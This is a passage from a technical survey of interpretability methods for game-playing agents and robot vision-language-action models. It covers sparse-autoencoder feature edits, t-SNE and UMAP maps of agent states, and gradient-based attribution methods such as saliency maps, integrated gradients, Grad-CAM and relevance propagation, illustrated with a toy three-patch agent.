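| π0.5, movement-generating part (four layers) | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

Only the OpenVLA row looks like the CoinRun result, and even there the effect was not task-specific, because intervening on features selected for one task lowered success about as much on others. Intervening had almost no effect in the vision-language part of π0.5, while doing so in the movement-generating part broke nearly everything. That breakdown is expected from damage to general machinery, so it is little evidence of what a particular feature means.

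### How far the findings transfer

The method does not work equally well on every model. As a basic check, Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time. OpenVLA's success rate fell to about zero at three of the four layers tested, although the reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 fixed steps, so a tiny error can select the wrong step, and the errors accumulate. Grant and colleagues found the same failure in OpenVLA, but not in a version that outputs continuous movements.

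Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on five models. For π0.5, averaging the activations over all movement tokens before reconstructing them reduced the success rate from 81% to 3%. The same averaging made almost no difference for SmolVLA (67.2% against 66.4%) and raised X-VLA's success rate from 51% to 80%. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tested, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

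The features themselves are even harder to compare because each autoencoder learns its own list, so feature 128 in one model doesn't correspond to feature 128 in another. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) therefore compares seven robot policies using statistics, such as how well a model's features predict later actions, instead of matching individual features. Swann and colleagues' features were more general when the training data was more varied. Hilton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a very different system, CoinRun, where they judged on average about 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000.

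### What a name adds and what it costs

Bekkemoen criticised heatmaps for showing where an agent responds but not what it responds to there. In one CoinRun frame, the agent's estimate of its chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The feature display attributed most of the drop to the *buzzsaw* feature at the location of the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background and had set off the buzzsaw detector. A heatmap would have highlighted only the character's location, which seems a sensible thing for the agent to consider, so it could not have exposed the error.

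Interpreting learned features takes a lot of human judgement. The CoinRun percentages above are averages of ratings by two researchers, who sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Swann and colleagues checked each candidate feature within an episode, across episodes and over the whole dataset, and discarded the ambiguous ones. Jin and colleagues avoid this work by ranking features automatically against the robot's motion, but they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, name internal directions by finding the closest words in the model's own vocabulary. They used directions related to speed and direction of movement to steer a simulated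 and a physical robot. Naming directions this way takes less human effort, though it presumably works best for features that correspond to a word.

A feature's name can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice, because an object and its usual position go together during training. A feature that seems to mean "soup" may really mean "the place where the soup stands". Grant and colleagues recorded activations from the movement-generating part of π0.5 while it controlled a physical arm during one task, then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They replayed whole activations rather than single features, but any feature named from scenes with a fixed layout could likewise encode the position instead of the object.

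The remedy is to vary the layout during the test. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes such an experiment with a variant of the autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of directions. The researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket, but edited the features at the word for that object to match a different object. They moved the objects and the basket before every trial. The robot reached for the substituted object in all 60 trials and completed the task with it in 93.3%. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the rates were 88.3% and 75.0%. Because the positions kept changing, the edited features must have represented the objects rather than places on the table.

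## Embedding-based methods: maps of how the agent groups its states

Embedding-based methods cover thousands of an agent's states at once. A person examines the states that the network represents similarly and works out what they have in common.

### From play to a map

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, describe the procedure for Atari agents like the one Mnih and colleagues built:

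1. Let the trained agent play. For each state, record the screen, the value estimate and the activations of the last hidden layer. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 512 activations for each of 120,000 states.
2. Reduce each list of activations to two numbers. They first used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to get from 512 numbers to 50. The t-SNE algorithm did the rest.
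3. Colour the points by value estimate or by a hand-made feature, such as the number of bricks left.
4. Look at the screens in each cluster and describe what they share.

The last hidden layer is a natural choice because each Q-value is a weighted sum of its activations. To see what the layer can reveal, suppose the three-patch agent has two hidden units, one holding min(b, 0.5) and the other holding p, and consider three states:

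| State | Ball | Paddle | Score display | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

Image A is closer to image C than to image B, but the hidden layer maps A and B to the same point because the network has discarded everything that distinguishes them. A saliency map of A alone would not show this.

If the network had a third hidden unit that copied the score display but had no effect on the output, A and B would be 0.8 apart, while A and C would still be 0.1 apart. The map would then group states mainly by the score display, although the agent ignores it. Like a linear probe, a map of activations can pick up information that the network never uses.

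### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turn distances into probabilities. If x_i is the list of activations for state i, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Combining the two directions gives each pair a single probability, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ)/2n, where n is the number of states. Pairs of points y on the map get probabilities too, from a different formula:

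$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This second curve falls off more slowly, which lets moderately distant states spread out on the map. The extra spread is needed because a plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane.

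The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The measure penalises separating close neighbours more than placing distant points close together. If a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.10 but the map pulls them apart so that q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the total. If instead p = 0.01 and q = 0.10, the pair's own term is about −0.02. The measure penalises this second error only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1, so a larger q for this pair leaves less for the true neighbours. t-SNE therefore mainly keeps neighbours together, and constrains the distances between other points much less.

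The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point takes into account. More exactly, it is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of a point's neighbour probabilities. Thirty equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 30, while three neighbours with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8. The algorithm adjusts each point's σᵢ until the point's perplexity matches the chosen value. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend values between 5 and 50.

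### What the picture distorts

t-SNE evens out cluster sizes because σᵢ shrinks in dense regions and grows in sparse ones. In the *Distill* article *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) applied t-SNE to two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and it plotted them at about the same size.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, claims that a robot's successful runs occupy a compact region while its failures are dispersed. The t-SNE plot cannot establish this, but the PCA plot and the chart of the variance in each dimension from the same analysis are much better evidence.

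Distances between clusters are also unreliable, since the function t-SNE minimizes barely depends on them. Wattenberg and colleagues tried three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the three looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the layout well, but when each cluster had 200 points, no perplexity they tried did. Random noise also formed convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2.

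They advise looking at several perplexities and, for some data, several runs. Researchers do not always have a firm rule for choosing among the results. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which analyzed simulated fighters and their opponents, compared eight perplexities and settled on 250 because it gave the clearest picture. It also fitted a statistical model to the activations and chose the model's settings by numerical criteria, so it did not depend on the picture alone. *S2A2* (2026), on robots that use sound, starts t-SNE from a PCA layout and fixes the random seeds, which makes the map repeatable, though it can still be misleading.

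Even real structure in an embedding may not come from training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) uses PCA to compare trained robot policies with untrained ones that have random weights. The untrained networks showed a similar level of structure when the policies received a compressed code instead of the camera image, but not when they received full images. This comparison is easy to run, and any claim about what an agent has *learned* to group should probably include it.

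### What researchers read from the Atari maps

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues extended their agent to 49 Atari games and published t-SNE maps for Space Invaders. One map combined two hours of the agent's play with thirty minutes of human play, and the two sets of points had similar structure and partly overlapped. They took this as a sign that the network's representation generalizes to play other than its own. They may be right, but similar screens would also appear close together in maps of many networks that had learned little.

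Zahavy and colleagues got more specific findings by colouring and inspecting the clusters. In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. The agent stayed in these clusters until it finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced above or below the remaining bricks. A bug occasionally let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and those states formed a separate cluster. Their value estimates were high, like those of the other tunnel states.

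Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network discovers a hierarchy of sub-goals by itself, and that this explains the success of such agents. That seems too strong, because part of the hierarchy on the map comes from the rules of the game. Destroyed bricks do not return during a level, so any agent that digs a tunnel will pass from "before" states to "after" states and not go back.

The maps were more convincing as a debugging tool. In Seaquest, a submarine must collect six divers to earn a large bonus. The agent's map separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but the agent's value estimates were no higher when it had a diver, and it never collected more than two. In Pacman, states that showed a valuable bonus box had lower value estimates than others. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which capped every reward at 1. They also found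 that the first states of a game, which the procedure pads with blank frames, formed separate zones with wrong value estimates.

### Adding the order of events

A scatterplot leaves out how the agent moves between clusters. To include this, Zahavy and colleagues built a simplified model of the game in which each cluster is a single state and each passage from one cluster to another is a "skill". They grouped the states by their two t-SNE coordinates and their value estimate, using a version of the k-means algorithm that also considers neighbours in time. A state joins the cluster whose centre μ is closest to the whole stretch of play around it:

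$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{k=-w}^{w} \lVert x_{t+k} - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

The researchers then used the observed moves between clusters to estimate the probability of going from each cluster to every other. They tried 15 to 25 clusters and several window sizes w, and selected a model using four criteria, including how well its values matched the agent's and how predictable its transitions were. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better on all the criteria. For Breakout, the automatic clusters agreed with those the researchers had found by hand.

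This is decent evidence that the clusters mean something. But clustering the t-SNE coordinates is questionable, because t-SNE distorts the distances that the clustering relies on. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations themselves, but preferred the coordinates because clustering them was fast and gave "nice results".

Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, focus on the order of events in simulated walking bodies. They describe each moment by the body's state, its action, and the next state and action, then reduce these to two dimensions with UMAP, a newer method similar to t-SNE. They choose the number of clusters partly by how often the body leaves its current cluster and how consistently it goes to the same next one. They found repeating cycles of phases in all three bodies. On their measure, which has a maximum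 of 1, the two-legged HalfCheetah scored 0.85, the four-legged Ant 0.46 and the upright Walker2D only 0.02. The measure also falls when phases last longer, so these scores do not rank the gaits by regularity. A HalfCheetah phase lasts about one time step, while Walker2D stays in each phase for many. The maps describe the gait but not how the network represents it, because they do not use hidden layers, and two different networks that moved a body identically would produce the same map.

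The same trade-off appears when researchers compare agents. One agent's hidden layer has no obvious correspondence to another's, so *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) instead maps the game's memory, which has the same format for every agent. This map shows which situations each agent gets into, but not how the agent represents them.

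### Building the clusters into the agent

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, tried to make the clusters part of the computation. Their agent turns the screen into an embedding h of 256 numbers. For each action it also stores 20 learned keys, each paired with a fixed return v between −25 and 25. Attention compares the embedding with the keys, and the Q-value is the weighted sum of the returns:

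$$w_i^a = \frac{\exp(h \cdot h_i^a)}{\sum_j \exp(h \cdot h_j^a)}, \qquad Q(s, a) = \sum_i w_i^a v_i$$

If three keys represent returns of 25, 0 and −25 and have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the Q-value is the weighted sum of the returns, 14.5. These weights apply to stored keys, whereas those in most attention maps apply to places in the image.

On a t-SNE map, the embeddings formed clear groups around the keys, while those of an ordinary Q-learning agent were hard to separate. The grouping is partly by design, because training pushes states towards keys. A decoder, a network that learns to rebuild the screen from the embedding, was more informative. It can turn a key into a picture of what the key stands for. In Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures contained yellow blobs in various places, which Annasamy and Sycara interpreted as remembered positions of Pac-Man.

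The pictures were tested by choosing actions according to which picture the current screen most resembled. These choices matched the agent's at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine actions, so the pictures capture only a small part of the policy. Giving the rebuilding task more weight in training made the pictures look better but lowered the game score by about 45%.

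The pictures did lead to useful experiments. Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent passed without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. They conclude that the agent had memorized situations rather than learned how objects relate. A few hand-made cases cannot show how common such memorization is, but they test the interpretation, which a t-SNE map alone does not do.

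### Whom the maps are for

Shi and colleagues object that clusters mean little to people without a background in machine learning. This applies to the scatterplot more than to the findings. Readers need no technical knowledge to understand "It digs a tunnel on the left, then keeps the ball above the bricks." But to reach that finding, an expert has to choose the features, inspect the screens and know which distances to ignore.

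Unlike saliency maps, these maps also show how the policy as a whole divides up its states. They give little insight into why the agent moved left at a particular moment, but they can show whether it treats a collected diver as important, which would otherwise take a great many saliency maps to find out.

Colours can also mislead experts, which is a more serious problem. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so a map that shaded smoothly from low balls to high balls would look the same whether the agent followed the ball or the opponent's paddle.

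### Maps of robot policies

Researchers now use these maps on vision-language-action models, often to see whether a model groups its inputs by task or by scenery. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines a model's representations while a robot opens microwave and cabinet doors. Before robot training, the representations formed four clusters that followed the layout of the kitchen, such as whether a stove or a tabletop stood in front of the robot. This layout hardly matters for reaching an overhead door. Additional training that tied the representations to the robot's position brought similar phases of the task together across kitchens.

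Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to interpret clusters automatically. They collected 24,000 samples from the robot model GR00T N1.5, grouped them without first drawing a map, and had a second AI model label each large cluster from its five most central samples. Clustering the full activations gave about 15,700 clusters on average, many with a single sample. Applying PCA first reduced this to about 26. The labels were much alike, mostly about picking up objects and putting them in a container.

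Wulff and colleagues got tighter clusters when they weighted the image and instruction tokens by the attention each received from the part of the model that generates movements. The attention weights probably contributed little, because the formula applies softmax to averages between 0 and 1, which limits the largest weight to about 2.7 times the smallest. The weighted version also clusters the image and instruction tokens instead of the noisy movement tokens, and Wulff and colleagues suggest this change is the likely reason for the improvement.

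Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, combined maps with behavioural tests. They put π0.5 in ten simulated scenes with six objects each and changed only which object the instruction named. The robot went for the object from the scene's original task in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. UMAP maps of the instruction's representation suggested what had changed during fine-tuning on these tasks. Before fine-tuning, points clustered by requested object. Afterwards, points in the middle layers clustered by scene, while those in the first layer still clustered by object.

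Because such a picture can mislead, Jiang and colleagues also split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each one's variation the scene explained beyond what the requested object explained:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene+object}} - R^2_{\text{object}}$$

The researchers computed the object's share in the same way. From the second layer on, fine-tuning raised the scene's share and lowered the object's share in all 12 components. The researchers do not claim that this shift caused the robot's mistakes. Linear probes could still identify the requested object almost perfectly, so the network still contained information about the instruction, even though the instruction seldom determined where the arm went.

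## Gradient-based methods: how sensitive the output is to each pixel

Unlike embedding maps, gradient-based methods explain one decision at a time. They measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and they compute this for every pixel at once using a calculation already used to train networks.

### The basic map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model in which a pixel's importance is obvious. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image x⁰ it behaves almost like one:

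$$f(x) \approx f(x^0) + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x_i^0), \qquad g_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x^0}$$

The saliency map shows |gᵢ|, the absolute value of the derivative. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest value across a pixel's colour channels.

Computing the map takes one forward pass of the image through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the output and multiplies by the local derivative of each operation until it reaches the pixels. For an Atari agent with four stacked frames as input, a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all 28,224 input values.

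In the three-patch agent, f = 4 min(b, 0.5) + p + 0s, the ball has a brightness of 0.8. The first term is flat there, so the gradient is (0, 1, 0) for the ball, the paddle and the score display. The map therefore assigns zero to the ball, even though the ball contributes 2.0 of the total output of 2.6. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since making the ball slightly brighter or darker would not change the output, but it is a poor guide to which patches produce the output. If the ball dimmed to 0.4, the gradient would become (4, 1, 0) and the ball would be the most salient patch.

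The map's appearance also depends on how its values are displayed. Taking the absolute value of the gradient hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the output, which Abhishek and Kamath (2022) call a major drawback in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*. But the sign can be hard to interpret. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a light background gives negative gradients, while a light ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They also cap values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

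### Which output to differentiate

The maps of an agent's different outputs can differ a great deal. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that makes the difference easy to see. After the convolutional layers, the network splits into two streams. One estimates the state value V(s), and the other estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better an action is than the state's general value. The network combines them into Q-values, subtracting the average advantage over the N available actions:

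$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

Wang and colleagues mapped |∇V(s)| and |∇A(s, a\*)|, where a\* is the action with the largest advantage. They show two frames from the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The advantage map showed little when no car was in front and much more when a car was immediately ahead. This fits the game, since steering matters most just before a collision, but two frames are weak evidence for a general pattern.

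A map of the Q-value mixes the two. The mixture may tell us mostly about value, because the choice of action often makes little difference to Q. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, while the average state value was about 15. To explain a choice, one can compare the two best actions, as with object saliency, by differentiating the gap itself:

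$$\nabla\big[Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)\big] = \nabla\big[A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2)\big]$$

The subtraction cancels V exactly and also works for an ordinary Q-network without separate streams. It also removes a possible flaw in the advantage map. Adding the same amount to every advantage leaves all the Q-values unchanged, so a pixel that changes all the advantages by the same amount could appear in the map of A(s, a\*) without affecting the agent's actions.

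Agents that output action probabilities raise a similar issue. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to maximise a class, they used the raw scores that go into the softmax, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Probabilities have a further problem for saliency maps. With two actions and raw scores z₁ and z₂,

$$\nabla \pi_1 = \pi_1(1-\pi_1)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

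The factor in front is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The map is therefore faint when the agent is confident, whichever pixels that confidence depends on. A map of the difference between raw scores does not fade in this way.

### Multiplying by the image and averaging over noise

The simplest refinement multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the output. In a linear model, the derivative is the pixel's weight, so this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. For the three-patch agent, the method gives (0, 0.6, 0), which is right for the paddle but still misses the ball.

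Multiplying by the pixel values usually makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image rather than the network. The multiplication also gives every pixel with a value of 0 a score of 0. If 0 means black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly.

SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, which is that plain gradient maps are speckled with seemingly random pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to matter. They took one image, changed it gradually by an amount too small for a person to see, and followed the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives changed considerably, although the network classified every version correctly. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

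$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

Averaging does little to fix saturation. With 15% noise, the ball's brightness falls below 0.5 in only about 2.3% of the copies, or roughly one in a set of 50. The ball's expected score is therefore 4 × 0.023, or about 0.09, while the paddle's score stays at 1.

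The evidence for SmoothGrad was a visual inspection of 200 images, in which Smilkov and colleagues found its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that the speckle might accurately reflect a network's dependence on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing makes the map less accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that SmoothGrad's added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range that an image can have, and measures the resulting extra noise at up to about 12.6%. In the three-patch agent, the score display has a brightness of 0.9, so 15% noise would push it above the maximum of 1 in about a quarter of the noisy copies.

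### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed their method to handle saturation. They require that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although only the input could have raised the output.

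Integrated gradients, which Hilton and colleagues applied to a layer's activations in CoinRun, solve this by fading the image in from the baseline x′ and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline for the three-patch agent, the ball's brightness is 0.8α, which stays below 0.5 until α reaches 0.625. The derivative is 4 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 2.5, and multiplying by 0.8 gives the ball a score of 2.0. The paddle's derivative is always 1, so the paddle scores 0.6, and the display scores 0. The scores (2.0, 0.6, 0) add up to 2.6.

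The sum is no accident. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and completeness can be used to check the approximation. With 20 steps, the ball gets 1.92 instead of 2.0, so the total is 2.52, about 3% too low. If the error is too large, the program can use more steps.

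Attention weights also lack completeness, because they add up to 1 whatever the output is. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related objection to treating attention as attribution. In a recurrent network with attention, an input can also influence the output through the network's memory, which the attention weights leave out. Gradients include every differentiable route from input to output.

The method's weakness is that its scores depend on the baseline. With a grey baseline of 0.5, the ball is already bright enough at the start, so it gets 0 and the paddle gets 0.1. With a white baseline, the ball again gets 0 and the paddle gets −0.4. All three sets of scores are complete, because each sums to the change in output from its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier.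 This suits Atari games with black backgrounds fairly well, but it suits a robot's camera less well, since a black image there is more like a view with the lights off than a view of an empty table. An object that is itself black scores 0 with a black baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0.

Expected Gradients addresses this by averaging over many baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as a generalisation from one reference value to a distribution of them. For the three-patch agent, averaging the results for the black and grey baselines would give (1.0, 0.35, 0). The result then depends less on one colour, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

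The mathematical case for integrated gradients has also needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method. Those conditions may still not be the ones a user wants. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, min(1, 3), and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while a method based on Shapley values gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

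### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients can also fail to distinguish between objects in the same picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the pixel-level maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same. These maps use guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass. The Grad-CAM method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which still has a spatial layout but responds to larger features such as object parts.

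The layer consists of feature maps Aᵏ, each a small grid that shows where one feature is active. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z positions of each map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, which leaves only regions that support the chosen output. On a benchmark for locating objects, Grad-CAM's best guess was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. The improvement is modest, and locating objects tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

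For the three-patch agent, Grad-CAM's result depends on where saturation happens. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one map for balls and one for paddles, and the rest of the network adds up each map over its positions. If the layer has already capped the ball's brightness at 0.5, Grad-CAM gives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for the ball and 0.6 for the paddle. If the cap comes later, the gradient for the ball map is 0, so Grad-CAM again gives the ball a score of 0.

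The method works for any differentiable output, and Cheng and colleagues list a 2019 study that used it on an agent. But three features that help with classifiers seem less suitable for agents:

- The averaging assumes that a feature matters in the same way everywhere. A ball on the right may favour "move right" and a ball on the left may count against it, so the gradients can cancel and give the ball a weight near 0.
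- ReLU removes evidence against an action, such as an obstacle that makes turning left a bad idea.
- The maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of Wang and colleagues' agent reduces an 84-by-84 screen to a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell stands for a block about 12 pixels wide, much larger than the ball in Pong.

Selvaraju and colleagues deal with coarseness by multiplying the map with guided backpropagation, which adds fine detail. Abhishek and Kamath note that the combination inherits the flaw of discarding negative gradients. (Some methods for transformers use a similar idea and weight attention maps by gradients.)

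### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to split a prediction into pixel contributions, positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. Their conservation rule requires the relevance R in every layer to add up to the output:

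$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

To move from one layer to the one below, each neuron k divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, the activation a times the connection weight w:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

An input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The calculation uses no derivatives, so a flat stretch in the function does not automatically block the signal.

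Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique answer nor a meaningful one. The three-patch agent shows why. A network can compute min(b, 0.5) in at least two ways:

1. As ReLU(b) − ReLU(b − 0.5). The two units output 0.8 and 0.3, and with weights of 4 and −4 they contribute 3.2 and −1.2. Both shares go back to the ball, which gets 2.0, and the paddle gets 0.6.
2. As 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − b). The unit outputs 0, so the ball gets nothing. The paddle is the only active input and receives the whole 2.6.

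Both results obey the conservation rule, and both networks produce the same output for every image. A different rule could assign the constant 0.5 its own share, which would return the paddle to 0.6, but the ball would still receive zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues turn this into a general objection by arguing that two networks with identical behaviour should get identical attributions. They show that relevance propagation and DeepLIFT violate this requirement. An explanation of a particular network should arguably reflect how that network is built, but that doesn't justify a score of 0 for the ball.

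DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced, comes closer to solving the problem. It runs the network on both the image and a reference input, and passes back the *difference* in each unit's activation. At a ReLU, the basic rule uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, in place of the derivative. The contributions C add up to the total change, as *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) writes it:

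$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

In the second network above, the unit outputs 0.5 for a black reference and 0 for the actual image. Multiplying that difference of −0.5 by the weight of −4 gives the ball a contribution of 2.0. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than integrated gradients, but it depends on the reference in the same way.

Beylier and colleagues chose relevance propagation to study agents because its maps were sharp and took less computation than perturbation maps. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and averaged the totals over the same 50 images throughout training. Because the images stayed fixed, a change in an object's score must come from the network and not from, say, the object's bright edges. Relevance propagation has many possible rules, so they also took the sensible precaution of repeating their main results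 with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation. Another precaution is a randomization test, which scrambles a network's weights to see whether its map changes.

### Changes that never occur in the game

The manifold objection, which Shi and colleagues took from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applies to gradients even without saturation or noise. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one pixel while the others stay fixed, but pixels in a game seldom change alone.

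Suppose the ball in Pong moves one pixel to the right, so that one pixel goes dark and its neighbour lights up. If the output's derivative with respect to each pixel is 3 and each pixel changes by 1, the effects on the output are −3 and +3, which cancel. The saliency map highlights both pixels, yet to a first approximation the movement does not change the agent's output.

The paper instead blurs a small region and measures the change in output. It interprets this as an approximate gradient in the direction of the blur, and suggests that restricting the gradient to this one direction is why its maps are easier to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it separately.

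None of the refinements removes this objection. SmoothGrad's noisy screens and the faded screens of integrated gradients would not appear in a game either. Relevance propagation uses only activations from the real image, and DeepLIFT adds just one artificial input, the reference, so the objection probably applies less to them. The table gives the scores for the three-patch agent and shows which objections each method resolves.

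| Method | Ball, paddle, display | Mainly answers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 1, 0 | – | Saturation, noise |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0.6, 0 | Sensitivity is not contribution | Saturation, black pixels |
| SmoothGrad (15% noise) | 0.09, 1, 0 | Noise | Saturation |
| Integrated gradients (black baseline) | 2.0, 0.6, 0 | Saturation | Choice of baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 2.0, 0.6, 0 or 0, 0.6, 0 | Maps that look alike for different outputs | Coarseness, saturation after the chosen layer |
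| Relevance propagation | 2.0, 0.6, 0 or 0, 2.6, 0 | Splitting the output without derivatives | Choice of rule, dependence on the network's construction |
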